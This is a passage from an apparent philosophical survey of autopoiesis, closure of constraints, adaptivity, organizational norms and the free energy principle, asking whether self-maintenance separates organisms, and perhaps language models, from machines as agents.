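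Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, applies this to the nervous system. When an animal moves, what it senses changes. That alters its neural activity, which alters how it moves. The loop sustains stable patterns of sensing and moving, and these make the animal a single behaving thing, much as the membrane makes the cell a single thing in space. Varela stresses that light and sound constantly affect this closed loop, but their effects depend on the activity already going on in it.

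Varela treated the immune system in a similar way. In 1974 the immunologist Niels Jerne had proposed that antibodies bind to one another as well as to foreign molecules, so the immune system is constantly responding to itself. If so, an infection disturbs a network that is already active. Jerne's theory later lost favour among immunologists, so the nervous system is the better example.

The problem with operational closure is that it depends heavily on what counts as an operation. Bich and Arnellos quote a 1992 definition by Paul Bourgine and Varela, which says that a system has closure if the results of its action remain within the system. A thermostat, its heater and the room together seem to meet this definition, even though none of them contributes to the existence of any other. The switch affects the heater, the heater affects the air, and the air affects the switch, so every result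 stays in the loop.

Bich and Arnellos exclude such cases by separating operational closure from organizational closure, in which the network also generates the components that carry out its operations. A cell has organizational closure, but the thermostat loop does not. Neither does a brain on its own, because the rest of the body supplies what keeps neurons alive. The choice between the two kinds of closure matters for the claim that something is at stake only for a system that has to keep producing itself. If a loop of effects is enough, the claim no longer distinguishes organisms from thermostats. If the network has to generate its own components, a nervous system can have something at stake only as part of a living body, unless its patterns of activity count as things it produces.

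### How the theory differs from Ashby's cybernetics

Ashby had already described organisms as machines that hold certain "essential variables", such as body temperature, within limits. He built a device called the homeostat, which did nothing until something disturbed it and then changed its own connections until it was stable again. Maturana and Varela took the remark about irrelevant materials from Ashby, and in 2010 Tom Froese and John Stewart argued that early autopoietic theory was committed to his framework.

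Bich and Arnellos reply that the two theories mean different things by "organization". For Ashby, a machine has a set S of possible states, and its organization is a mapping

f: S → S

which takes each state to the one that follows it. The parts are there from the start, and only their states change. In an autopoietic system the parts themselves come and go, and the organization is a pattern of relations between the processes that make and destroy them. Maturana wrote in 1970 that a living system has its own organization as the variable it holds constant.

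A second difference is that the homeostat is at rest by default, whereas a cell never is. Froese and Stewart gave the example of a robot that repairs itself after damage. Bich and Arnellos object that such damage comes from outside, while a cell's molecules degrade and need replacing even when nothing disturbs it. They add that Ashby's regulator is a separate part that blocks disturbances and needs at least as many possible states as there are disturbances, whereas an autopoietic network has no control centre and spreads the response across its components.

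This is a persuasive account of how cells differ from homeostats. It is less persuasive for Varela's wider class of autonomous systems, because Bich and Arnellos accept that operational closure, in the loose sense, is compatible with Ashby's machines. When Varela generalized autopoiesis to include the nervous system, he readmitted the kind of device that autopoiesis had excluded.

### Energy, and doing better or worse

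Bich and Arnellos agree with Froese and Stewart that the theory is too abstract. Maturana noted in 1970 that cells need energy-releasing reactions to drive those that build large molecules, but neither he nor Varela worked out what this requires of an autopoietic network. In the 1974 model, the catalyst makes links forever without using energy, and the Game of Life does not represent energy. Varela answered that a description in terms of matter and energy misses the particular circuitry that makes a cell an individual. That is true, as hurricanes show, but the definition does not help explain how a cell obtains and uses the energy it needs.

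Autopoiesis is also all or nothing. According to Varela, Maturana and Uribe, any change that an autopoietic system undergoes without disintegrating perpetuates its autopoiesis. A bacterium an hour from starvation is therefore as autopoietic as one in a rich broth. Most of the arrangements that Beer and colleagues counted contain a complete glider that will be gone at the next step, but its organization is just as closed as that of a glider that will survive. The definition only determines whether a system exists, so it can't describe an existing system as doing badly. Di Paolo later added adaptivity to the theory for this reason, and *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) uses the glider to distinguish three ways a system can be fragile.

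In *Patterns of Life*, Varela tried to explain through autopoiesis alone how things come to have significance for an organism. In his account, this happens because any breakdown, from a shortage of some molecule to a torn membrane, starts an action on what is missing. His example was the self-repairing ring of 1974. But no part of that ring detects a gap. The loose links drift in the same way whether or not there is a gap, and occasionally one drifts into it.

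## Closure of constraints: how a system maintains what makes it work

Operational closure is a circle of processes, and those processes depend on structures. A thermostat loop does not build its switch or heater, whereas a cell's own activity builds its enzymes and membrane. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) therefore look for the circle among the structures that direct a cell's processes, which they call constraints.

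Montévil and Mossio object that Maturana and Varela, in their account of autopoiesis, described organisms as open to energy and matter but closed in organization, without specifying which constituents form the closed circle. Without knowing these constituents, it is hard to say how an organism differs from the many other cycles in nature. Montévil and Mossio's answer combines an idea about causes from Robert Rosen with one about work from Stuart Kauffman.

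### Rosen's catalysts and Kauffman's engines

Rosen started from a process that turns A into B, which he wrote as a mapping:

f: A → B

In the Aristotelian vocabulary that Rosen revived, when f turns A into B, A is the material cause of B (what B comes from) and f is the efficient cause (what brings the change about). In a cell, f could be an enzyme. Enzymes wear out, so something has to make f. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could lead to an infinite regress, in which a second catalyst would make f, a third would make the second, and so on. Rosen's solution was a system that itself produces the last catalyst it needs, so that the chain closes on itself.

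Rosen concluded that organisms are exactly those material systems that are "closed to efficient causation". Raw materials can come from outside, but the system must itself produce every efficient cause that acts within it. (He also concluded, though this is disputed, that no computer program can fully capture an organism.) Montévil and Mossio accept that the causation is circular but find Rosen's version too abstract, because biologists cannot use it to identify the efficient causes in an actual cell.

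Kauffman follows the chemist Peter Atkins in defining work as a constrained release of energy. *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) explains this idea with a steam engine. When coal burns in the open, its energy spreads into the surrounding air. When it burns in an engine, the cylinder confines the expanding steam so that it can only push the piston, which turns a wheel.

The cylinder that constrains the gas in an engine comes from a factory. Kauffman pointed out that constraints channel energy into work and that building constraints also takes work, so a system can use some of its work to build more constraints. Enzymes, for instance, channel energy from a cell's food, and the cell uses part of that energy to make enzymes. Montévil and Mossio identify Rosen's efficient causes with constraints in this physical sense.

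### The four definitions

Definition 1 covers constraints. Take a process in which A becomes B. Something, C, is a constraint on that process at a time scale τ if it meets two conditions:

1. The process goes differently under C's influence than it would without C.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process, at time scale τ.

Here τ is the characteristic time of the process, such as the time blood takes to go round the body. Without blood vessels, oxygen would only diffuse through the body. The vessels carry it close to every cell, and their layout does not change while they do so. Over longer periods the body grows new vessels, but the vessels still count as a constraint on oxygen flow.

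An enzyme is less straightforward, because it changes during the reaction it speeds up. It binds to the starting material and then returns to its original state when it releases the product. So an enzyme is a constraint at the time scale of the whole reaction, although it changes at shorter scales and decays at longer ones. The starting material is not a constraint, since the reaction uses it up.

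Montévil and Mossio identify the constraint in the heart as its architecture, meaning its fibres, its chambers and the paths along which electrical signals spread. This architecture is much the same after a beat as before it. The heart looks like a counterexample because it seems to lose energy to the blood, but they reply that the energy comes from chemicals in the heart muscle cells, and that each beat turns these chemicals into waste.

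In most cases, the laws of physics would allow a process to happen even without the constraint that enables it. But a reaction that takes a moment with an enzyme might take centuries without one, which is too slow for an organism that has to act within its lifetime.

Definition 2 concerns dependence between constraints. Suppose that C₁ constrains one process and that another constraint, C₂, acts on the process that makes C₁:

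A₁ → B₁, under constraint C₁, at time scale τ₁

A₂ → C₁, under constraint C₂, at time scale τ₂

A constraint C₁ depends on another constraint C₂ when the process that C₂ constrains produces features C₁ needs to act as a constraint. Montévil and Mossio call C₂ "generative" for C₁. An enzyme depends in this way on ribosomes and on messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene that a ribosome follows to assemble a protein. Neither the ribosome nor the RNA is consumed in the process, so both are constraints on it.

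Dependence between constraints differs from dependence between reactions in a chain. If one enzyme makes a substance that another enzyme uses as raw material, the second reaction depends on the first. But neither enzyme has made the other, so the enzymes, which are the constraints here, do not depend on each other.

Under Definition 3, C₁ depends directly on C₂ if C₂ constrains the last step in producing or maintaining some feature that C₁ needs. In animal and plant cells, for example, a newly assembled protein may get its final shape from other proteins in the endoplasmic reticulum, a system of membranes inside the cell. The shape of an enzyme made this way depends directly on those proteins and only indirectly on messenger RNA, but the number of copies of the enzyme depends directly on the RNA. Montévil and Mossio admit that they do not justify the importance of directness theoretically,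 but they suggest that less direct dependence could not hold together anything as complex as an organism.

With these pieces in place, Definition 4 covers closure itself. A set of constraints has overall closure if every constraint in the set

1. depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set, and
2. has at least one other constraint in the set that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

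A closed set of constraints has strict closure if it cannot be split into two closed sets. Without this condition, two unrelated bacteria in the same drop of water would count as one closed system, because each constraint depends on at least one other in the pair and at least one other depends on it. Montévil and Mossio use "closure" on its own to mean strict closure.

A cell contains many small circles of mutual dependence. The enzyme RNA polymerase assembles the RNA that makes up much of a ribosome, and ribosomes assemble the proteins that make up RNA polymerase. Montévil and Mossio reserve the term "closure" for the largest set of mutually dependent constraints that biologists can describe, so they would not call this pair closed. Both structures also belong to a larger circle that includes the membrane and everything else the cell maintains. Likewise, a heart and lungs depend on each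 other, but only the whole set of organs is closed.

### Five constraints, three of them closed

Montévil and Mossio illustrate the definitions with a diagram of five constraints, in which arrows show which constraints act on the production of others.

| Constraint | Depends on another constraint | Is generative for another constraint | In the closed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | yes | no | no |
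| C₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| C₃ | yes | yes | yes |
| C₄ | yes | yes | yes |
| C₅ | no | yes | no |

The closed set is a ring in which C₄ constrains the production of C₃, C₃ constrains the production of C₂, and C₂ constrains the production of C₄. If any one of them is removed, the other two will eventually disappear as well.

C₁ is outside the ring because nothing depends on it. It is like a cow's hoofprint in mud, which the cow made and which channels the next rain, but which does not help maintain the cow. C₅ contributes to the ring but is outside it because nothing in the diagram maintains C₅. Similarly, a valley may bring a stream to the cow's field without the cow maintaining the valley. A closed system can therefore rely heavily on its surroundings. It needs energy and matter from outside, and it may also need constraints that it did not make.

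Each constraint in the ring has two time scales, the one at which it acts and the one at which another constraint acts to produce it. C₃ acts at τ₃, but its production takes place at τ₄, the scale at which C₄ acts. Subtracting the time scale of production from the time scale of action gives:

- for C₃: τ₃ − τ₄
- for C₄: τ₄ − τ₂
- for C₂: τ₂ − τ₃

The three differences add up to zero, so unless all the time scales are the same, at least one difference is positive and at least one is negative. The ring must therefore contain a constraint that acts faster than it is made and another that acts more slowly than it is made.

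A constraint can more easily remain stable when it acts faster than it is made. An enzyme can complete a reaction many times while ribosomes build its replacement, and it appears unchanged on the time scale of one reaction. Stability is harder to maintain when the process a constraint acts on takes longer than the constraint's own production. Alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that helps deposit mineral in bone, acts on such a process, so it can be a stable constraint only if cells steadily supply it.

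No snapshot of an organism can show closure, because the processes involved take place over different time scales. For an adult mammal, Montévil and Mossio estimate that a description would have to cover time scales from fractions of a second, for nerve signals, to a substantial part of the animal's life, for the upkeep of its bones. The theory also describes the same enzyme as unchanging and as something the cell constantly has to replace. These descriptions are compatible because the enzyme stays unchanged during a reaction but needs replacing over a longer period.

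### Systems that fail the test

A ball rolling down an inclined plane does not meet the second definition. The plane is a constraint, since it directs the ball and is unchanged by the rolling, but the rolling does nothing to produce or maintain the plane.

The thermostat fails to meet the same condition, even though it is part of a loop. Dependence between constraints requires one part to help make or maintain another, but the parts of this loop only affect each other's states.

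The water cycle also lacks closure of constraints. Mossio and Bich excluded it because it does not produce the slope of the land. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, add a more basic reason, which is that clouds, rain and rivers do not constrain one another. When part of a cloud turns into rain, that part no longer exists. The stages of the cycle are material causes in Rosen's sense, and the things that direct the water, such as the ground, lie outside the cycle.

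Flames and Bénard cells come closer to closure. Mossio and colleagues credit them with a minimal form of self-maintenance, because the pattern as a whole constrains the flow of energy and matter that sustains it. These systems still lack closure because each has only one constraint, and closure requires each constraint to depend on another.

That verdict is less secure than the others because it depends on how we count constraints. Someone could describe a candle flame's heat and its draught as two constraints that maintain each other. Mossio and colleagues would presumably reply that the heat and draught are two aspects of one structure, but the definitions contain no rule for telling aspects from parts. A bacterium does not raise this difficulty, since its enzymes, ribosomes and membrane are plainly different parts with different jobs.

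### What a circle of processes leaves out

Kathryn Nave argues that enactivists should replace operational closure with closure of constraints. Recent enactive definitions require precariousness, meaning that each process in the network would run down without the others. Nave objects that some simple machines also meet this requirement.

Nave's example is a robot that plays swingball, a game of hitting a ball tied to a pole. The robot swings its arm whenever the ball comes past, and each hit keeps the ball circling. The ball soon stops if the robot doesn't hit it, and nothing triggers the robot's arm once the ball has stopped. The two processes depend on each other and both are precarious, so together they have operational closure. If engineers also programmed the robot to hit harder in a strong wind, the system would begin to meet the enactive conditions for being an agent. Nave takes this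 as a sign that the conditions are flawed.

In her view, the definition leaves out how structure and activity depend on each other. The ball stops circling without the robot, but the ball, the pole and the robot's arm stay as they were. An organism's structure, by contrast, breaks down unless the organism's activity rebuilds it. Enactivists who define autonomy as a circle of processes treat the structures that carry out those processes as a fixed background. This describes a machine well, but it omits the feature that was supposed to give organisms something at stake.

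A machine can lack closure even if it maintains one fragile constraint. Nave imagines an automatic digger that cuts a channel down a hillside. Water runs down the channel and turns a wheel, which powers the digger. The soil is so poor that the channel keeps collapsing, so the digger has to keep digging. The channel is a perishable constraint that makes possible the work that maintains it. But it depends on the digger and the wheel, which last without it and which nothing in the loop rebuilds. For closure, the system would have to produce them as well.

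The example also shows that closure of constraints doesn't rule out machines. If the digger and the wheel wore out and the system continually rebuilt them, along with whatever did the rebuilding, the system would meet the definition in the same way as a cell. The objection to existing machines concerns how they persist.

Nave's argument about what is at stake is persuasive. In the swingball case, the robot can lose only a pattern of movement, and it is hard to see why that would be bad for it. With closure of constraints, failure destroys the thing that was acting. The drawback, as with Bich and Arnellos's organizational closure, is that a nervous system does not qualify through its activity alone. The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?* reports that Nave, who has since published a book on the subject, still considers constraint closure a promising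 basis for understanding minds.

### Leaking hoses and panic attacks

Montévil and Mossio also use closure to define biological function. A constraint has a function if it belongs to a closed set, as the heart does. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, objects that theories of this kind are too liberal because they attribute functions to things that obviously have none. The objection applies to a whole family of theories, including a 2009 account by Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, which predates the four definitions.

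The objection goes back to a case that the philosopher Christopher Boorse devised in 1976 against an earlier theory. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak and gives off a gas that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, yet nobody would call that its function. Garson considers three conditions that defenders of the approach have added to exclude such cases:

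- Gerhard Schlosser requires complexity. A system must be able to keep itself going in several different ways, depending on the circumstances, whereas the hose can only leak.
- Mossio, Saborido and Moreno require organizational differentiation. Different parts must make different contributions to the upkeep of the whole, which excludes candle flames.
- Peter McLaughlin requires a benefit. The activity must be good for the system, and nothing is good or bad for a hose.

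Garson argues that panic disorder meets the requirements of complexity and differentiation. On a standard psychological theory, a panic attack begins when someone mistakes a harmless sensation, such as light-headedness in a yoga class, for the start of a heart attack. Afterwards the person watches more anxiously for odd sensations, and so finds more of them. The person also avoids yoga, and so never learns that the posture was harmless. Vigilance, false beliefs and the attacks themselves each contribute differently to sustaining the disorder, and by more than one route. Yet clinicians regard panic disorder as a dysfunction, and Garson thinks a theory of function should respect that. Garson also objects that McLaughlin's condition introduces the notion of a system's good without explaining it in scientific terms.

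The 2015 definitions easily exclude the hose, because the hole directs the flow of gas but no process in the example produces or repairs the hole. The gas only stops anyone from closing it. Panic disorder is harder to exclude. Vigilance and a false belief are fairly stable during any one attack, and the attacks renew them, so they look like constraints that depend on one another.

Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, points out that the panic cycle is only part of a person, and that Montévil and Mossio reserve closure for the largest set of mutually dependent constraints. But the panic cycle depends on the body and not vice versa, so the two are not mutually dependent. If vigilance and false beliefs maintain each other directly, they form a closed set of their own inside the person, much as a parasite does.

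A better defence is that panic attacks and beliefs do not maintain each other directly. An attack may strengthen a belief, but ordinary cell chemistry must then maintain the connections between neurons that store it. If that maintenance counts as the last step, the belief depends only indirectly on the attack, and the panic cycle is not closed. This defence also casts doubt on the view, held by some enactivists, that networks of habits are autonomous in their own right.

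The objection weakens the theory of functions more than the argument about agency. Garson grants that the organizational approach may work as a theory of biological autonomy. Montévil and Mossio claim that every organism has closure, but not that everything with closure is an organism. The argument against artificial agents requires only that self-maintenance be necessary for having something at stake, so a few strange systems that also maintain themselves would not refute it. A counterexample would have to be an agent that lacks closure.

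Rider's main reply is that closure of constraints is a theoretical model, a deliberately simplified description that researchers adapt to particular systems, and that Garson mistakes it for an analytic definition. An analytic definition must fit all the right cases and no others, so one clear counterexample refutes it. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can have at most two of generality, realism and precision in full. A very general model will fit some unexpected things, and Rider thinks the proper test is whether it helps research. One of Rider's examples is work by Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto, who grew breast cells in a three-dimensional gel and modelled tissue growth as the result of several constraints that experimenters can vary.

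Garson had anticipated part of this reply. Defenders of the organizational approach cannot reject the use of counterexamples, because they themselves use hoses, flames and hurricanes as counterexamples when they refine their conditions. And panic disorder is real, so a theory of biological function should give the right answer about it.

Rider's reading also creates a problem for anyone who wants to use closure to decide what can be an agent, because a useful model need not mark a boundary in nature. If closure of constraints is only a research tool, its poor fit to a language model shows only that biologists would gain little by applying it there, not that language models lack autonomy. Nave needs the stronger claim that closure is a real difference between organisms and machines, and anyone who makes that claim has to answer the counterexamples one by one.

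## How self-maintenance is said to give a system norms of its own

Closure of constraints describes what causes what inside an organism. The tradition also tries to derive from self-maintenance the norms that an agent needs.

A bacterium exists only as long as its own chemistry keeps rebuilding it, so whatever helps or hinders that chemistry also helps or hinders its survival. According to this argument, that is why sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, and why it ought to swim towards sugar and away from poison. Such a standard is an intrinsic norm because it comes from the system's own organization.

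Most critics attack the "ought" in the argument's conclusion, but its first premise also needs care, because some machines depend on their own activity too. Nave gives the example of the control centre near Reading that balances supply and demand on Britain's electricity grid and keeps the power lines at 400 kilovolts. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it failed for long enough, its backup generators would run out and it would stop working. Its transistors and copper wires would still be there, so it could start again when the power returned, whereas a starved bacterium loses the enzymes and membrane it would need to start again.

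### Precariousness and the limits of viability

Beer and Di Paolo divide precariousness into three kinds of fragility. Systemic fragility means that the individual can fall apart as a whole. Processual fragility means that its processes stop if the others that enable them stop. Thermodynamic fragility means that the system runs down without energy. For each kind, Beer and Di Paolo ask which aspects of a system are built into its definition and which emerge, since only the emergent ones need upkeep. In the Game of Life, the grid and the rules are built in, so no event in the game can damage them. A glider emerges from them and can disappear while the grid remains.

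Beer and colleagues use this idea to distinguish two kinds of limit on a system's viability, the range of states in which it can continue to exist. Whoever builds the model sets an extrinsic limit. A programmer might declare a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below 5 units, although the simulated chemistry would run just as well at 4. An intrinsic limit, such as a glider's, follows from how the system holds itself together, and only this kind could support a norm of the system's own.

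Biologists rarely have intrinsic limits to work with. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, point out that models of cells take the cell's existence for granted and add a condition for death, such as a hole in the cell wall above a certain size. In real cells, the boundary between life and death is hard to find. Some cells recover from stages of self-destruction that biologists had thought irreversible, and some dormant organisms revive after their metabolism has almost stopped. Dormancy also fits poorly with the derivation's premise, because a dormant organism lasts for a time while doing very little to maintain itself.

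The limits also depend partly on observers. Beer and colleagues count a glider as gone if anything disrupts its organization. They acknowledge that its limits would move if a glider that immediately re-forms counted as having survived. What counts as the same system is partly up to us, but once we have settled that, what keeps the system going is an objective matter.

### Adaptivity

Di Paolo noticed in 2005 that when Maturana and Varela explained what an autopoietic system has to do, they often added that otherwise it disintegrates. He objected that this all-or-nothing test cannot account for illness or fatigue, and that it leaves the system nothing to respond to, because once autopoiesis has failed, the system no longer exists.

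Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that it is drifting towards the limit of its viability and to act before it gets there. An invented example shows the difference this makes. An organism has a food reserve R of 10 units and dies when R reaches 0. Its upkeep costs 1 unit a minute, and in its present surroundings it takes in 0.5 units a minute. After t minutes its reserve is:

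R(t) = 10 − 0.5t

The organism dies after 20 minutes. A second organism is identical except that when its reserve falls to 4, which happens after 12 minutes, it moves to a place where it takes in 1.5 units a minute. If we ignore the time the move takes, its reserve from then on is:

R(t) = 4 + 0.5(t − 12)

It is back to 10 after 24 minutes, by which time the first organism has been dead for 4.

Both organisms are alive for the first 20 minutes, and the definition of autopoiesis does not distinguish between them. McShaffrey and colleagues call a state "transiently viable" if the system is alive but on course to die, and "asymptotically viable" if the system will settle into a condition in which it can stay alive. The organism with the smaller reserve can therefore be better off. A reserve of 4 in the rich surroundings is asymptotically viable, provided something eventually stops the reserve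 from growing, while a reserve of 10 in the poor surroundings is only transiently viable.

The second organism responds at 4, so it doesn't need to detect that 0 is fatal and may have no means of doing so. Beer and colleagues make a similar point about the glider, which is not sensitive to all the surrounding cells that determine whether it is about to break up. They also cite work showing that an agent can stay alive by tracking a stand-in for what it needs, although such behaviour may be more fragile. For example, an animal that looks for sweetness does well until it encounters an artificial sweetener.

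The household robot also passes this test. If R is its battery charge, the robot moves to where it can recharge when R falls to 4. But when R reaches 0, the robot stops cleaning, whereas the organism falls apart. Di Paolo therefore requires adaptivity in addition to self-production.

In 2014, Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert also distinguished having a norm from following it, with a model of a simple metabolism. High levels of radiation are bad for people, for example, but people cannot sense radiation, so the norm has no effect on what they do until they invent a detector. Conversely, in the example above, the rule "move at 4" keeps the organism alive, but nothing connects the rule to the metabolism that makes 0 fatal. If a programmer wrote it in, the organism follows its norm by luck. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest that the processes that set the norm must have some effect on the processes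 that control behaviour, and they concede that their own model does not meet this condition.

### Bickhard's flame and bacterium

The philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard reached a similar position by comparing two kinds of self-maintenance. A candle flame has the simple kind. As a review of Bickhard's work, *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons*, explains, the flame lasts only while its temperature stays above the threshold for combustion. The flame has one way of maintaining that temperature, and it keeps burning the same way as the wax runs low, until it goes out.

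A bacterium has what Bickhard calls recursive self-maintenance, which means that it maintains its ability to maintain itself by changing what it does as conditions change. It swims fairly straight while the sugar concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a new direction, and then swims again. It needs to be able to switch between swimming and tumbling because swimming straight helps to maintain it only if it is heading the right way.

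Being able to do more than one thing makes error possible. A bacterium makes an error if it keeps swimming straight as the sugar thins out, because it could have done something else, whereas a flame has only one thing it can do and so cannot do the wrong thing.

Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, treat recursive self-maintenance as the threshold at which surroundings can mean something to a system. Yet they also say that a much simpler system has something at stake. Dust grains in an electrically charged gas can gather into helical strings. The strings channel the flow of charged particles, and that flow pulls the grains together. When the flow stops, the grains repel one another and the strings dissolve. Hinrichs and colleagues regard this as closure of constraints in inorganic matter, though they don't claim that the strings are alive, and they note that laboratory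 versions need a voltage and a gas flow from outside.

If the strings have something at stake, precariousness and closure are not enough for norms in any interesting sense. A string of dust can break up, but it is hard to see why that would be bad for the dust or the string. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises the same worry about chemistry. Autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up their own production, can meet the definition of autopoiesis in non-living matter without having any purpose. García-Valdecasas thinks that accounts based on closure of constraints do no better at specifying norms. Bickhard's distinction helps because neither the dust nor the reaction switches to another way of maintaining itself.

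### Functions with and without a history

A version of the derivation also applies to the parts of an organism. When biologists say that the function of the heart is to pump blood, they partly explain why animals have hearts, and they set a standard that a diseased heart fails to meet. Hearts also make noise, but a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective. A theory of function has to account for both the explanation and the standard.

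Mossio, Saborido and Moreno's 2009 account bases a system's norms on self-maintenance. On this account, a heart is still there partly because its pumping helps maintain the body that maintains it, and it ought to pump because otherwise the body's organization would cease to exist. The main rival, which Mossio and Bich rejected, is the selected effects theory, on which a heart ought to do what natural selection favoured hearts for doing.

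The two accounts agree about ordinary hearts but disagree about stranger cases. Imagine that chemists assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, so that it had no ancestors. Its enzymes would have functions on the organizational account as soon as it began to maintain itself, but would have none on the selected effects theory, however well they worked. The organizational account suits a theory of agency because its norms belong to the individual that exists now. A history of selection, by contrast, can belong to things that do not maintain themselves, perhaps including the trained parameters of a language model.

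Selection explains the function of sperm cells better than self-maintenance does. Sperm do nothing to keep a man alive, but their ancestors' success at fertilizing eggs explains what they are for. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno replied in 2011 that successive generations can together form a self-maintaining organization. This gives sperm a function, but it weakens the advantage self-maintenance had over selection, which was that it located norms in the individual. If the organization that persists extends over generations, its norms no longer belong simply to the individual.

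The phrase "cease to exist" does not fit eyes, since people who lose their sight go on living. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno therefore distinguish indispensable traits from dispensable ones. An organism can maintain itself under several regimes, or overall arrangements of its parts, and a dispensable trait contributes to one of these. This is sensible biology, but it means that the eye is necessary for one way of living rather than for life itself.

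### Does "needed for survival" imply "ought"?

Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, argues that the derivation of norms from self-maintenance fails even for the heart. Defenders say a system must behave in a certain way because otherwise it would cease to exist. Corti applies the same reasoning to rain, which would not exist if the sun did not warm the water. It doesn't follow that the sun ought to warm the water or that doing so is its function.

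One reply is that rain does nothing to maintain the sun, whereas the parts of an organism maintain one another. Corti answers that this mutual maintenance is still only causal. The parts would disappear without one another, which is important to how they persist, but it doesn't follow that any of them ought to do its job. Corti accuses the organizational approach of moving too quickly from conditions internal to a system to norms intrinsic to it.

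Corti tries several ways to repair the argument. It doesn't help to read "exist" as "come into being" or as "persist", or to speak of the whole organism instead of its parts. Some defenders treat closure as a timeless pattern of relations, which suggests that a part might be inconceivable outside the whole. The norm would then resemble the rule that a wife must have a spouse, which is a rule about how to use the word "wife".

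Corti suggests that the derivation still seems natural because we already regard the existence of living things as good, and because we describe organisms in the language of action, as doing things in order to survive. Both habits bring in norms that the theory's vocabulary of processes and constraints does not contain. Corti thinks Garson's panic disorder example reflects the same problem.

The simplest answer is to make the "ought" conditional, so that the bacterium ought to find sugar if it is to survive. That is true, but it is also true that the sun has to warm the water if there is to be rain. The defender still needs to explain why survival is the bacterium's goal when rain is not the sun's. One explanation is that the bacterium's enzymes are there because of what they do for the bacterium, while the sun is not there because of what it does for rain. This difference is real, and it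 goes some way towards justifying talk of goals. Corti replies that the explanation is still causal, and that selected effects theorists face the same gap because selection is also a causal process.

Another answer, McLaughlin's, is to accept that a living thing's existence is good for it. This closes the gap by assuming the value that the theory was meant to explain.

Adaptivity offers a better answer, and Corti expressly leaves regulation aside. The water cycle has no mechanism that responds to a shortage of rain, but the second organism in the example has one that responds to a shortage of food, and it can respond too late. Suppose the journey to the richer place takes 5 minutes, during which the reserve keeps falling by 0.5 a minute. The organism must then set off before its reserve falls to 2.5. Its metabolism determines that figure, so an organism that sets off at 2 is too late by a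 standard that nobody outside it chose. The organism has both a mechanism that can go wrong and a stake in getting it right, whereas a thermostat has only the mechanism and a flame has, at most, only the stake.

This supports norms in a modest sense, in which the system's own workings set a standard that the system can fail to meet. It does not show that the bacterium has a reason to go on living, or that anything is wrong when it dies. Persistence also cannot be the only standard, because some cells dismantle themselves in a way that protects their neighbours, as McShaffrey and colleagues note. The case against artificial agents may require only the modest sense, but the more modest the norm, the harder it is to show that only self-maintenance could produce one.

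Corti suggests that the organizational approach might do better to adopt the link as a definition. Biologists could agree to say that a part "ought" to do whatever the organism's persistence requires of it. This could be useful in research, but it would not help to show that robots have no norms, because an engineer could adopt a different definition.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed another way to connect persistence with norms. The free energy principle began as a theory of the brain, and Friston later extended it to living things in general. It starts from the observation that an organism spends nearly all its time in a small fraction of the states its matter could be in. Fish, for example, are almost always in water. The less probable a state is for a given system, the higher its surprisal:

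surprisal = −ln p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of the sensory state s. A state with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of about 4.6. According to Friston, a system that persists must keep its surprisal low on average.

A system usually has no direct way to work out its surprisal, because that would mean taking account of every possible cause of what it senses. It can instead reduce a quantity called free energy:

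F = −ln p(s) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x | s)]

In this formula, q(x) is the system's current estimate of the external causes x, and D measures how far that estimate is from the best one available given s. D is never negative, so free energy F is never lower than surprisal, and reducing F lowers the upper limit on surprisal. The system can reduce F by improving its estimate, which is perception, or by changing what it senses, which is action.

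In the food example, a reserve of 2 is rare for this kind of organism and therefore surprising. Moving to the richer place makes its state less surprising. The principle thus provides a scale of better and worse, which autopoiesis alone lacked. Some supporters of the principle have concluded that it includes or improves on the theory of autopoiesis.

Nave objects that the principle fits a pendulum equally well. If someone pushes a pendulum, it swings for a while and then returns to hanging straight down, its most probable state. Ashby had drawn the same comparison and welcomed it, since he thought survival was just stability under disturbance. But the comparison is a problem for anyone who wants to say that organisms have real goals, because either talk of goals is only a convenient way to describe stable systems, or pendulums have goals too.

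Other enactivists point out that the mathematics does not require a system to produce itself. It assumes a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and the outside passes. Friston's followers compare this to a cell membrane, which the cell has to make. But a Markov blanket is a statistical relation between variables, so a system can have one without making anything.

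Enactivists also object to the assumption that a system settles into a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in any particular state no longer changes. Organisms grow and learn, and caterpillars become butterflies. A supporter of the principle could treat a whole life as one steady state, within which the organism switches between familiar routines. This would cover the food example, where the richer place was available all along. It works less well for someone who learns to drive, because she can then do things she could not do before. The critics think this conflicts with current versions of the principle, but they do not claim that no future version could resolve the conflict. In 2017, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese proposed a compromise that keeps the principle but uses enactive conditions, such as autonomy and adaptivity, to limit the cases in which it implies a mind.

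The two approaches can also differ on what is good for a system. Illness is the usual state of someone who has been ill for twenty years, so her recovery would be surprising if the probabilities came from her own past. Taking them from healthy members of her species avoids that result, but then the standard no longer comes from her own organization, and somebody has to decide which members are healthy.

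## From self-maintenance to action: the definition of an agent

A kitten has to stay warm to live, but its mother may keep it warm. Self-maintenance might explain why warmth is good for the kitten, but to be an agent, the kitten also has to act to keep itself warm.

### Constitutive and interactive autonomy

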